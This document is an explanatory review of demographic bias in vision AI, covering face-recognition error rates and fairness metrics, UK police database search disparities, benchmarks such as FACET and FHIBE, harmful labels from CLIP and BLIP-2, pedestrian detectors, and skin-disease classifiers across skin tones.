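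Developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms by March 2026, when Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* listed QazSmartVision, Paravision and Cloudwalk among the most accurate. Singal (2026) reported in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the leaders had changed again by September but demographic disparities persisted.

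### Why fairness metrics disagree

Reducing each row to one score makes it easier to compare hundreds of algorithms across 50 groups, but the choice of score can reverse the ranking, as three invented algorithms show.

| Invented algorithm | False matches per million comparisons in four groups | Worst ÷ best | Worst ÷ geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Q | 5, 5, 5, 20 | 4 | 2.8 |
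| R | 1,000, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

The geometric mean is the fourth root of the product of the four rates. Q is fairer than P by the first ratio, but P is fairer by the second because it performs equally well on three groups and unusually well on the fourth. R is perfectly fair by both ratios, although it makes a hundred times as many false matches as P does on P's worst groups.

NIST compared several such metrics in 2022 and found none ideal, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. One difficulty, which R illustrates, was that a metric can wrongly rank an algorithm with near-zero errors for one group and slightly more for another below an algorithm that is worse for both. NIST's leading candidate was the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates. Nearly all algorithms scored between 1 and 2 for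 false non-matches, but their scores for false matches ranged from 6 to more than 300.

A 2024 international standard requires both that measure and the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality and which is 0 when all groups have the same error rate. But *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) reports research by the testing company Fime and academic partners showing that no single metric can reliably assess demographic bias in face recognition. A buyer is safer with the error rates for each group, from which any of these metrics can be calculated.

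### Poor photographs and false non-matches

NIST attributes false matches and false non-matches to different causes. False non-matches depend strongly on image quality. A camera may underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin. If nobody adjusts the camera for a very tall or short person, it photographs them at an angle. Any of these problems can make two pictures of the same person look different.

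False match rates differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent. NIST explains that these differences arise when an algorithm gives systematically higher similarity scores to pairs of different people in one group, and that under-representation of the group in the training data can cause this.

The 2019 results fit this account. African Americans and white Americans had the lowest false non-match rates on mugshots, which police take with equipment standardised to photograph people of all races well. On the lower-quality border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had higher rates than others. The comparison is imperfect because African Americans and African-born travellers are different populations, but the results are hard to explain if dark skin is difficult to match under any conditions.

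Cook, Howard and colleagues (2019) had already suggested that cameras contribute to skin-tone differences in face matching. They had 363 volunteers use eleven commercial face-capture systems in a mock checkpoint at a biometrics laboratory in Maryland and, unlike NIST, measured how much light each person's facial skin reflected. Volunteers with less reflective skin took longer to get through and had lower similarity scores when the software compared them with earlier photographs of themselves. Reflectance predicted both better than self-reported race did. The effect on the scores varied between systems and almost disappeared with the most accurate one.

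Better lighting and cameras can therefore do much to reduce false non-matches but will do little about false matches. A traveller whom a gate wrongly rejects can often try again, while the person at risk from a false match may not know that a comparison took place.

### From pairs of photographs to database searches

A police force usually compares one photograph with a whole database, which specialists call the gallery. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that nevertheless return someone above the threshold. In the simplest design, a search is a long series of one-to-one comparisons, and NIST (2022) calculates the rate for a person from group *i* as

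FPIR(*i*) = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − FMR(*i*, *j*))^*n*(*j*)

Here *n*(*j*) is the number of people from group *j* in the gallery, and FMR(*i*, *j*) is the rate at which people from group *i* falsely match people from group *j*. When false matches are rare, the result is close to the sum of *n*(*j*) × FMR(*i*, *j*) over all groups *j*.

If an algorithm falsely matches strangers within a group once in a million comparisons, and the gallery holds 10,000 people from that group, about 1% of searches for group members who are not in the gallery will return a wrong person. If the false match rate is twenty times higher, 18% will. The risk also grows with the number of similar people enrolled, so a group that is over-represented in a police database faces more false matches even if the algorithm has the same false match rate for every group.

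NIST's search test can be used to roughly separate the effect of the gallery's makeup from how often algorithms confuse people in the same group. The gallery holds border photographs of about 350,000 people from four regions, including 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. In results that NIST highlights, the false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for Eastern European women, and about 19 times as high for West African women. The gallery has 3.4 times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, and 0.38 times as many West African women. If false matches fall almost entirely within a group, dividing the false positive ratios by these gallery ratios leaves about 60 for East Asian women and 50 for West African women, so most of the difference between 200 and 19 comes from the gallery's makeup.

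Some search algorithms show much smaller gaps. NIST highlights a result in which no group's rate exceeds three times that of Eastern European women, and in 2019 some highly accurate search algorithms had differences in false positives too small to detect. These algorithms can use the whole gallery as a reference instead of treating a search as separate comparisons, for instance by lowering the scores of a face that resembles unusually many of the people enrolled.

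### The British police database

About 25,000 times a month, British police compare stills from security cameras, phones and social media with the more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5* says that the government commissioned an independent test of the search software in winter 2023. The National Physical Laboratory (2025), the UK's measurement institute, carried out the test. According to its report, an operator can change the settings for how many candidates a search returns and how similar a face must be to appear among them.

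Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims* gives the false positive identification rates, which the laboratory broke down by ethnicity and sex:

| People searched for | False positive identification rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

Of 1,000 searches for Black women who were not in the database, about 99 would return at least one wrong person. That rate is about 25 times the rate for Black men and nearly 250 times the rate for white people. As with the gender classifiers of 2017, a single figure for Black people hides the fact that most of the errors affect women.

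These rates apply at a lower threshold, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The laboratory had also found that error rates depended on the threshold in 2023, when it tested an NEC algorithm for London's Metropolitan Police. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that false positives increased at thresholds of 0.58 and 0.56, where a statistically significant imbalance affecting Black people began to appear.

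Raising the threshold reduces false matches in every group, but finding no significant imbalance at a high threshold does not show that the algorithm treats groups equally. In the invented example, raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.50 lowers the false match rate from 0.135% to 0.003% for group A and from 2.3% to 0.135% for group B. The gap narrows from 2.1 to 0.13 percentage points, but the ratio rises from 17 to 43. A small test might record too few errors at the higher threshold to reveal this disparity.

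A stricter setting also gives police fewer leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the system, despite its known bias, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

The Home Office has since bought a new algorithm, which it says showed "no statistically significant" bias in testing. The strength of this claim depends on the threshold and on how many searches the testers ran for each group. A separate report by the National Physical Laboratory (2025) evaluates an Idemia algorithm for the Home Office's new matching service.

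### The industry's defence and the systems in use

The Security Industry Association argues that the gaps are a poor guide to how the best products perform. In the 2019 report, six suppliers had search algorithms with undetectable differences in false positives between groups, and the association says some of these companies supply the FBI and US border control. It also objects to the emphasis on ratios. One algorithm's false match rate on mugshots was ten times as high for Black women as for white men, but was still only 0.1%. Only four of 116 algorithms exceeded 1% for any racial group or sex.

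The low absolute false match rates are a good defence of face matching for unlocking a phone, where the software makes a single comparison and impostors are rare, but a weak defence of it for searching large databases. With 10,000 similar people enrolled, a false match rate of one in a thousand would produce about ten wrong candidates per search.

The first point is correct about the leading algorithms, but customers do not always use them. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reported that the police database was running version 5.5 of the software when version 5.9 was current. Cognitec told the outlet that upgrades since 5.5 had improved accuracy and greatly reduced bias, but police searches using the old version did not benefit from them.

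Deployed systems also use lower-quality pictures than NIST's portraits. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the best algorithm for mugshots misses about one correct match in 500, but one in 30 when comparing kiosk pictures with visa photographs. Security-camera stills can be far worse, and no large collection of them comes with reliable identities and demographic labels, so nobody has good figures for demographic gaps in accuracy on such images. The US pharmacy chain Rite Aid used low-quality images to look for shoplifters. Federal regulators later barred it from using face recognition in its stores for five years, noting higher false positive rates in stores serving mostly Black and Asian communities.

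The association adds that trained people review the results before police act. In many investigations the software applies no minimum similarity score and always returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, so the reviewer makes the decision. But reviewers are a limited safeguard, because people tend to misjudge the same pairs of faces that algorithms do and are less accurate on faces of races other than their own.

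The association also wrote that US police had used the technology for more than a decade without any example of it contributing to a mistaken arrest. By March 2026, the Federation of American Scientists had counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests, mostly of Black people. An error rate can't be calculated from these nine cases, and the software was rarely the only failure. For example, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams without checking his alibi after the software matched him to a shadowed, low-quality video still.

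## Benchmarks of people in everyday photographs

Most software that processes pictures of people does not identify individuals. A photo library tags a picture "guitarist", an image search finds pictures of nurses, and a car's camera system detects pedestrians. The face in such a picture may be small, turned away or hidden, so the models also rely on clothing, hair, posture and surroundings. Results for face matching therefore do not carry over to these models.

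Researchers test these models on everyday photographs labeled for people's gender and skin tone. They have found wide gaps between groups in some occupation labels and wider gaps in offensive labels. The gaps are mostly small when a model only has to detect people, and which skin tones it detects better depends on the photographs and the detector.

### Occupation labels

Meta's benchmark FACET contains 31,702 photographs of 49,551 people. Gustafson and colleagues chose 52 categories of people, mostly occupations, sports and pastimes. Trained annotators in six countries drew a box around each person who fitted a category and recorded the person's perceived gender, age group and hair. Three annotators rated each person's skin on the Monk scale, and each chose at least two neighbouring tones, so most people count under several tones. The annotators perceived 67% of the people as male and 21%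 as female, and gave only about 3% the darkest tone.

Gustafson and colleagues tested CLIP's zero-shot classification on the photographs that show a single person. They measured recall, which for nurses is the share of nurses that CLIP labels as nurses. The table gives some of the largest differences in recall between people perceived as men and people perceived as women.

| Occupation or pastime | Higher recall for | Gap in percentage points |
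|---|---|---|
| Dancer | Women | 21.7 |
| Retailer | Women | 17.0 |
| Gardener | Men | 16.4 |
| Reporter | Women | 16.0 |
| Craftsman | Men | 13.6 |
| Nurse | Women | 12.9 |
| Labourer | Men | 10.3 |
| Skateboarder | Men | 8.8 |
| Hairdresser | Women | 5.2 |

Several of these gaps, such as those for nurses and labourers, follow stereotypes. An average over all 52 categories would hide the gaps, because the one for gardeners almost exactly cancels the one for reporters.

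A gap in recall may arise because CLIP uses a person's gender as a clue to the occupation, or because the photographs of men and women differ, for example if the male dancers are breakdancing and the female ones are in ballet costume. There is some evidence that CLIP uses gender to identify retailers, because it also gave that label wrongly to women more often than to men, by 3.8 points. A category needed only 50 pictures of each gender to qualify, and with so few, a gap of five points can easily be due to chance.

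### Tags that are correct but unequal

Recall cannot reveal every kind of bias, because a tagging service can favour one group even when all its tags are correct. Dozens of tags could correctly describe a portrait of a senator, including "official", "suit", "smile" and "hairstyle", but the service returns only a few of them.

*Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial services on photographs of members of the US Congress and on pictures they had posted on Twitter. Human raters checked the tags, and the study concluded that tags can be both correct and biased. Images of women received three times as many tags about physical appearance as images of men. Occupation cannot explain this difference, because the men and women hold the same job. The services also recognised women in the pictures at much lower rates than men.

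### Offensive labels

Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, measured how often models label a person as an animal. They used Casual Conversations, two collections of videos that Meta made for fairness testing. The second, more varied collection has 5,567 participants from seven countries, who stated their own age and gender. Annotators judged their apparent skin tone on the Fitzpatrick scale.

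The researchers cropped the faces from the videos and ran them through several sizes of CLIP and through BLIP-2, a later model also trained to write captions. Each model scored every face against the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, plus "people" and "face". They classed twenty of the labels as harmful: 18 kinds of ape and monkey, "pig" and "cockroach". A face counted as harmfully labelled if most of its five highest-scoring labels were among those twenty.

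| Model | Harmful labels, darkest skin (type VI) | Harmful labels, lighter skin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all models | 72.9% | 21.6% | 3.4 |
| BLIP-2 | 44.5% | 6.7% | 6.6 |

The test design probably inflates the rates of harmful labels. Very few of the available labels describe people, and a model that must return five may include primates because they look more like human faces than most objects do. The ratios are more informative because the same labels were available for every face. Lighting and pose in a single clip cannot fully explain the results, since 245 participants received harmful labels in all of their videos. The rate fell sharply when people wore face masks, so the models were probably responding to the mouth and nose.

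Unlike the skin-tone gap, the gender gap changed direction between models. One version of CLIP gave harmful labels to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 gave them to 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men.

BLIP-2 scores higher than CLIP on standard tests such as matching pictures with captions, but the ratio between its rates of harmful labels for dark-skinned and light-skinned people is more than twice CLIP's. Hazirbas and colleagues conclude that progress on such tests does not reduce the disparity between skin tones. That is true of the ratio, but BLIP-2 applied harmful labels to both groups less often than the average model did, and the difference between the groups' rates was 38 percentage points, compared with 51 for the average model.

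Larger CLIP encoders did not produce harmful labels consistently more or less often than smaller ones, but they gave those labels much higher confidence scores. The researchers calculated confidence by converting a face's similarity scores for all the labels into shares that add up to one. A larger encoder may give its top labels bigger shares whether or not they are harmful, and the paper has no comparable figure for harmless labels. The higher confidence still matters because developers often suppress labels below a confidence threshold, and such a filter would catch fewer of the larger models' harmful labels.

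Newer multimodal models answer questions instead of choosing from a list of objects. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) asked eight of them about 1,505 photographs of faces, with questions such as whether the person was a doctor or a nurse. For many of the questions, the only defensible answer was "cannot tell". The rate of unfavourable answers differed between groups by 0.2 to 6.2 points, depending on the model. But Llama-3.2-Vision made an unsupported judgement on 99.0% of the questions that cannot be answered from a face, compared with 6.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Llama's rate was almost the same for every group. *FairLens* grouped people by annotated race, gender and age, so its results do not show whether the skin-tone gap in CLIP and BLIP-2 persists in newer models.

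### Finding the people in a picture

A person detector draws a box around each person in an image. To score it, researchers compare its box with one drawn by an annotator and divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotator's box is 100 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the detector's box is the same except that it extends 100 pixels lower to include a bag on the ground. The shared area is 20,000 pixels and the total is 30,000, so the overlap is 67%. This counts as a detection at the usual 50% threshold but not at the stricter 75% threshold.

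Gustafson and colleagues tested two detectors, Faster R-CNN and the transformer-based DETR. The table gives the percentage of people in FACET that each one found.

| Detector and required overlap | Lightest tone (Monk 1) | Darkest tone (Monk 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, 50% | 98.4 | 96.5 |
| Faster R-CNN, 75% | 85.0 | 80.4 |
| DETR, 50% | 99.0 | 98.2 |
| DETR, 75% | 93.3 | 90.1 |

Both detectors found nearly everyone at the looser standard, but Faster R-CNN missed 3.5% of people with the darkest skin tone and 1.6% of those with the lightest. Most of the gap at the stricter standard comes from people whom the detector found but boxed imprecisely.

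The gap in detection between skin tones varies with hair type. At the looser standard, Faster R-CNN missed 3.3% of bald people with dark skin (tones 8 to 10) and 1.0% of bald people with light skin (tones 1 to 3). Among people with straight hair, it missed 0.9% of those with dark skin and 1.6% of those with light skin, so skin colour alone cannot account for the gap. The widest differences come from small groups. At the stricter standard, the detector was nine points better on light-skinned people with dreadlocks than on dark-skinned ones, but FACET has only 296 people with dreadlocks in all.

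### A benchmark made with consent

FACET's photographs came from an existing collection, and strangers labeled them. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) introduced FHIBE, a Sony AI benchmark of 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people pictured were paid, agreed to this use of their images and can withdraw at any time. They reported their pronouns, ancestry and Fitzpatrick skin type themselves. Buying the images cost about $308,500, or roughly $30 for each one that passed the checks, and quality control, legal work and software added about $450,000.

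Payment also attracted fraud. Xiang and colleagues removed 3,848 images because the submitter might not have been the person pictured. They then searched online for a random sample of 400 of the remaining people and found 14, so some of the self-reported labels may still come from impostors.

The researchers tested ready-made models on eight tasks, including finding people and faces, locating joints, outlining bodies, and checking whether two photographs show the same face. The detectors included Faster R-CNN and DETR, as in the FACET tests. Across the tasks, models most often did best on people who were aged 18 to 29, had lighter skin or had Asian ancestry, and most often did worst on those who were aged 50 or over, had darker skin or had African ancestry.

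There were many exceptions. RetinaFace, a face detector, did best on women with the lightest skin type and Asian ancestry and worst on men with type II skin and African ancestry. Another face detector, MTCNN, did best on women with type II skin and African ancestry and worst on men with type IV skin and European ancestry. (FHIBE records pronouns; "women" and "men" here stand for "she" and "he".)

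The largest gaps appeared when Xiang and colleagues combined pronoun, age, ancestry and skin type, partly because the full combination produces 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each. The best and worst of many small groups will lie further apart than the best and worst of a few large ones. The researchers excluded groups of fewer than ten people and corrected for the number of comparisons. Those precautions guard against reporting a difference that does not exist, but comparing an extreme pair of groups can still exaggerate a real one.

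FHIBE's detailed labels also allowed the team to look for features that went along with errors:

| Task | Group with more errors | Feature linked to the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faces (RetinaFace) | Men | Baldness |
| Dividing a face into regions | Older people | Grey or white facial hair |
| Checking whether two faces match | Women | Varied hairstyles |

These are correlations, but they suggest more specific remedies than collecting more pictures of a group. A developer could train a face matcher to handle changes in hairstyle, for example. The face-matching test used the same false-match rate for every group, so the gap it found is in false non-matches. That gap does not explain why NIST found more false matches among women.

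CLIP also often misgendered people whose hairstyles did not fit gender stereotypes, such as men with long hair. When the prompts included a neutral option, CLIP chose it for 69% of men and 38% of women, as if men were the default. In another test, when the researchers blacked out the people in the pictures, CLIP became better at recognising indoor scenes and worse at recognising outdoor ones, especially in pictures of people of African ancestry. It had apparently associated people, particularly those of African ancestry, with outdoor scenes.

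Person detectors were more accurate on darker skin in FHIBE, the opposite of the result on FACET. Xiang and colleagues traced the disagreement to differences in the pictures, including body pose, people hugging, the shape of the image and how much of the body was visible. When they kept only pictures showing most of the body, Faster R-CNN's accuracy no longer differed significantly by skin tone. This does not prove that the gap vanished, because a smaller sample also makes any difference harder to detect. But the reversal is strong evidence that a skin-tone gap measured on one collection of photographs may be due to the collection as much as to the detector.

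About 45% of FHIBE's images come from Africa, compared with an estimated 3% of FACET's. FHIBE's subjects also tend to stand near the camera and in the middle of the frame, which makes them easier to detect.

### The dispute over pedestrians

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) claimed that object detectors work less well on pedestrians with darker skin. This matters for self-driving cars because failing to detect a pedestrian can lead to a death. They used BDD100K, a collection of street scenes from New York and the San Francisco Bay Area, and divided pedestrians by eye into lighter-skinned (Fitzpatrick types I to III) and darker-skinned (IV to VI) groups. They measured performance by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more people and draws fewer false boxes.

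| Test | 50% overlap: lighter / darker | 75% overlap: lighter / darker |
|---|---|---|
| Eight detectors, all labelled pedestrians | 92.0 / 91.4 | 67.1 / 55.9 |
| Same detectors, partly hidden people removed | 94.9 / 94.8 | 74.6 / 62.1 |
| One detector trained on BDD100K, by day | 91.8 / 91.0 | 63.9 / 58.4 |
| Same detector, at night | 81.4 / 91.7 | 41.7 / 53.2 |

The 11-point gap that made this study well known appears only under the stricter overlap standard. At 50% overlap, the detectors did almost equally well on both groups. BDD100K's annotators often included an umbrella or suitcase in a person's box, but the eight detectors were trained on a collection that usually leaves such objects out. Under the stricter standard, a detector could find a pedestrian correctly and still lose points for the shape of the box. A detector trained on BDD100K itself had a smaller gap of 6.3 points.

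Excluding partly hidden pedestrians slightly widened the gap in strict scores, so hidden bodies do not explain it. Darkness does not explain it either, since the detector did better on darker-skinned people at night, though the night pictures contained only 15 of them. Wilson and colleagues also tripled the weight of errors on darker-skinned pedestrians in training. The strict score rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker skin and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter skin, so the change helped both groups but barely narrowed the gap.

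The sample was small, with 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned pedestrians. The researchers calculated that a score based on 100 people could be off by 17 points. They estimated that confirming a five-point gap would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned pedestrians. All eight detectors did better on lighter-skinned pedestrians by the strict score, but they were all tested on the same 100 darker-skinned people, so the consistency of the results adds little evidence. The researchers also found the same pattern in BDD100K's larger training set, which is better evidence.

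In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight detectors on that larger set, which has 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned pedestrians, at 50% overlap. On average, the detectors missed 30.2% of the lighter-skinned people and 29.7% of the darker-skinned people, a difference that chance could easily explain. This is consistent with the 2019 study, which also found almost no gap at 50% overlap. Li and colleagues did not test the stricter standard.

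The eight detectors' average miss rates for lighter- and darker-skinned pedestrians are nearly equal partly because small gaps in opposite directions offset each other. The four general-purpose detectors missed 6.2% of lighter-skinned and 3.6% of darker-skinned pedestrians, and the advantage for darker skin was statistically significant in three of them. The four specialised pedestrian detectors missed 54.1% of lighter-skinned and 55.8% of darker-skinned pedestrians, with no significant difference in any of them.

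Age made a far bigger difference than skin tone. Li and colleagues found that detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults across four collections of street scenes. In *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, Brandão (2019) had found higher miss rates for children in all 24 methods he tested, but no significant differences by gender. Children's smaller size is a likely reason, since a child fills fewer pixels than an adult at the same distance, and missed pedestrians tended to be small in the picture.

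Lighting affected the gender gap most. By day, the detectors missed 17.2% of men and 17.3% of women. At night, they missed 33.2% of men and 36.6% of women, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. They also missed 47.2% of lighter-skinned people and 44.0% of darker-skinned people at night, which again contradicts the common expectation, though this difference could be due to chance.

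The claim that detectors miss darker-skinned pedestrians more often still appears as background in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025). That study of eight detectors examines how pose, hidden joints and a pedestrian's height in the image affect the gaps between groups. Controlling for height is sensible because a group that tends to appear further from the camera will be missed more often whatever its skin tone.

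More recent evidence does not support the claim as a general rule. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) tested the detector YOLO11 on FACET and another labelled dataset before using it to find people in a huge collection of web images. Differences between groups were generally small. On FACET, YOLO11 detected darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned people, the reverse of Faster R-CNN's result there.

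All these comparisons leave out the people who are hardest to detect. Annotators can judge skin tone only when a person is large and clear enough in the picture, so Wilson and colleagues excluded anyone whose bounding box covered fewer than 10,000 pixels. In the YOLO11 test, recall was about three points higher for people with a skin-tone label than for the larger group with a gender label. It is therefore still unknown whether detectors miss distant or badly lit pedestrians equally often across skin tones.

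## Tests of skin-disease classifiers on light and dark skin

Skin colour is part of the evidence in dermatology because the same disease can look different on light and dark skin, whereas it has no bearing on the right answer when software labels a face as male or female. Groh, Badri and colleagues give several examples in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024). The bull's-eye rash of Lyme disease is typically red or pink on light skin, but may be brown, black, purple or off-white on darker skin. Eczema looks red on light skin and purple on dark skin, where it is often also drier and thicker. The violet colour that doctors expect in lichen planus, an inflammatory rash, is more common on dark skin.

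A skin-disease classifier needs examples of each disease on each skin tone. Its measured accuracy on a skin tone also depends on which diseases appear in the photographs of that tone, because some diseases are much easier to recognise than others. Most of the studies below group images by Fitzpatrick skin type, usually combining the types in pairs.

### Fitzpatrick17k

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks Trained on Clinical Images in Dermatology* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fitzpatrick17k, a set of 16,577 photographs of 114 skin conditions from two online atlases. The diagnoses come from the atlases, and it is not known whether biopsies confirmed them. A dermatologist who checked 504 randomly chosen images judged that 69.0% clearly showed the labelled condition and 3.4% had the wrong label. *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*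 (2024) points out that this check covered only 3% of a dataset that many later models have used.

Two to five annotators judged the skin type in each image. On 312 images that a dermatologist had also rated, annotators chose the same type as the dermatologist about a third of the time and were within one type 78% of the time. The dataset has 7,755 images of skin types I and II and 2,168 of types V and VI. For 25 of the 114 conditions, it has no images of type VI skin.

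Groh and colleagues trained a convolutional network to identify skin conditions and varied the skin types in the training images. The table gives the percentage of test images the network diagnosed correctly. Random guessing would score 0.9%.

| Skin types in training | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15.8 | 16.9 | 22.2 | 24.1 | 28.9 | 15.5 |
| I and II | – | – | 15.9 | 14.2 | 10.1 | 9.0 |
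| III and IV | 10.0 | 13.0 | – | – | 21.1 | 12.1 |
| V and VI | 4.4 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 12.9 | – | – |

When trained on all skin types, the network did best on type V and about equally badly on types I and VI, so accuracy did not fall steadily as skin got darker. When trained only on light skin, it did worst on the darkest type, and when trained only on dark skin, it did worst on the lightest. This reversal is good evidence that the gap depends on the training images, because it would not occur if disease were harder to recognise on dark skin regardless of training.

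The network probably scored high on type V because of the diseases in those photographs. It got every image wrong for ten conditions and 93.3% of images right for another, so it will score well on any group with more of the easy conditions, whatever the skin colour.

### Diverse Dermatology Images

*Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) matched patients with light and dark skin to try to remove differences in disease between the groups. Its Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) dataset contains 656 photographs of lesions that Stanford clinics biopsied between 2010 and 2020, so laboratory analysis confirmed every diagnosis. Two dermatologists determined each patient's skin type from in-person visit notes and photographs.

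For each lesion on dark skin (types V and VI), the researchers looked for a lesion with the same diagnosis on light skin (types I and II), in a patient of the same sex and similar age. The matched set has 207 images of dark skin, 48 of them showing cancer, and 208 of light skin, 49 of them showing cancer. The other 241 images show skin of types III and IV and are not matched.

Researchers tested how well three classifiers separated malignant from benign lesions in photographs. ModelDerm was available online and had been trained on images of white and Asian patients. The researchers trained the other two, DeepDerm and HAM 10000, on existing image collections of mostly white patients. Three dermatologists judged the same photographs.

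Each result below is an area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen cancer higher than a randomly chosen benign lesion. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The classifiers had AUCs between 0.88 and 0.94 on their original test images.

| | All lesions: light / dark | Common diseases only: light / dark | After fine-tuning: light / dark |
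|---|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.68 / 0.70 | not possible |
| DeepDerm | 0.61 / 0.50 | 0.64 / 0.55 | 0.72 / 0.74 |
| HAM 10000 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.77 |
| Three dermatologists | 0.75 / 0.62 | 0.80 / 0.81 | – |

All three classifiers did worse on dark skin, and DeepDerm did no better than chance there. At their usual thresholds, ModelDerm detected 20 of the 49 cancers on light skin and 6 of the 48 on dark skin, while DeepDerm detected 34 on light skin and 11 on dark skin. HAM 10000 classified nearly everything as benign on both skin tones. It was trained only on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a magnifying instrument, while the DDI images are ordinary clinical photographs.

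The matching was imperfect because the researchers accepted a related diagnosis when they could not find the same one on light skin. Of the 48 cancers on dark skin, 32 were uncommon, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin. Some of the gap therefore probably reflects rare cancers that were scarce or absent in the classifiers' training data. Removing uncommon diseases eliminated the AUC gap for ModelDerm and for the dermatologists.

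The gap remained for the other two classifiers. Among common diseases, DeepDerm detected 30 of 42 cancers on light skin and 5 of 16 on dark skin. The difference is large, but 16 cancers are too few to measure it precisely.

Many classifiers are trained on diagnoses that dermatologists made from photographs, so they can learn the dermatologists' mistakes. The three dermatologists missed more cancers on dark skin, even among common diseases.

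### What fine-tuning did to the gap

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on new images. Daneshjou and colleagues fine-tuned DeepDerm and HAM 10000 on 60% of DDI, used 20% to choose the best version and tested on the remaining 20%. They repeated this with 20 random splits. Both classifiers improved on light and dark skin, and the performance gap between the two skin tones closed.

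The researchers had also tried three training methods meant to make a model work equally well across groups, using DeepDerm's original images. None narrowed the gap, which suggests that those images lacked the necessary examples. However, the methods balanced image sources rather than skin tones, so they addressed the gap only indirectly.

What the models learned from DDI is less clear. The new images added dark skin, rare cancers and the clinics' own style of photography, and the test images shared all three, so any of them could explain the improvement. Fine-tuning on the light-skinned images alone would help to separate these explanations. Each test split also contained only about ten cancers on dark skin. The result shows that a modest number of suitable images can greatly improve the classifiers, but not that they would perform equally well on light and dark skin at another hospital.

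### Doctors with and without an AI aid

A doctor usually makes the diagnosis, so an accurate classifier helps only if doctors use its advice well. In their 2024 experiment, Groh and colleagues showed 364 photographs of 46 skin diseases to doctors from 39 countries, including 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. The doctors typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. They then saw a classifier's suggestion and could add it, make it their leading diagnosis or ignore it.

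Without help, dermatologists included the right disease among their three answers 38% of the time and primary-care doctors 19%. The test was hard because they had only a single photograph and no medical history. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on types V and VI than on types I to IV, though for dermatologists this difference could be due to chance. Dermatologists' leading diagnosis alone was five points less accurate on dark skin, which was statistically significant. Primary-care doctors who saw mostly or only white patients had a gap of seven points.

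The classifier was about equally accurate on the eight main diseases for both groups, at 58% on dark skin and 56% on light skin. With its help, the share of correct leading diagnoses on those diseases rose from 27% to 36% for dermatologists and from 13% to 22% for primary-care doctors. But the primary-care doctors improved less on dark skin, and their accuracy gap between skin tones widened by five percentage points. The dermatologists' gap did not grow significantly.

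Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists may know less about which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, so they have more trouble judging the classifier's suggestions. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it showed that a classifier with equal accuracy on light and dark skin can still lead to unequal diagnoses, which tests of the software alone would miss.

### Foundation models and multimodal models

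In tests from 2025 and 2026, some current models still do worse on dark skin and others do not. Most of these tests are too small or too dependent on one collection of images to settle the question.

*Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (Tjiu and Lu, 2025) combined six studies that reported results by skin type. The pooled AUC was 0.89 for types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. This is the broadest evidence that a gap remains, but it draws on studies published since 2020 and does not separate the effect of skin tone from the effect of the diseases each group had.

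Foundation models train on large, varied collections and can then serve many tasks. Reports on them disagree even when they use versions of Fitzpatrick17k:

- *DermINO* (2025) presents a dermatology model whose accuracy its developers describe as stable across all six skin types.
- *Trustworthy and Fair SkinGPT-R1 for Democratizing Dermatological Reasoning across Diverse Ethnicities* (2025) reports that two medical multimodal models, MedGemma 1.5 and LLaVA-Med, did worst on type VI, with scores of 28.10% and 9.80%.

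Both papers promote their developers' own models, and a low worst-group score does not show how large the gap is.

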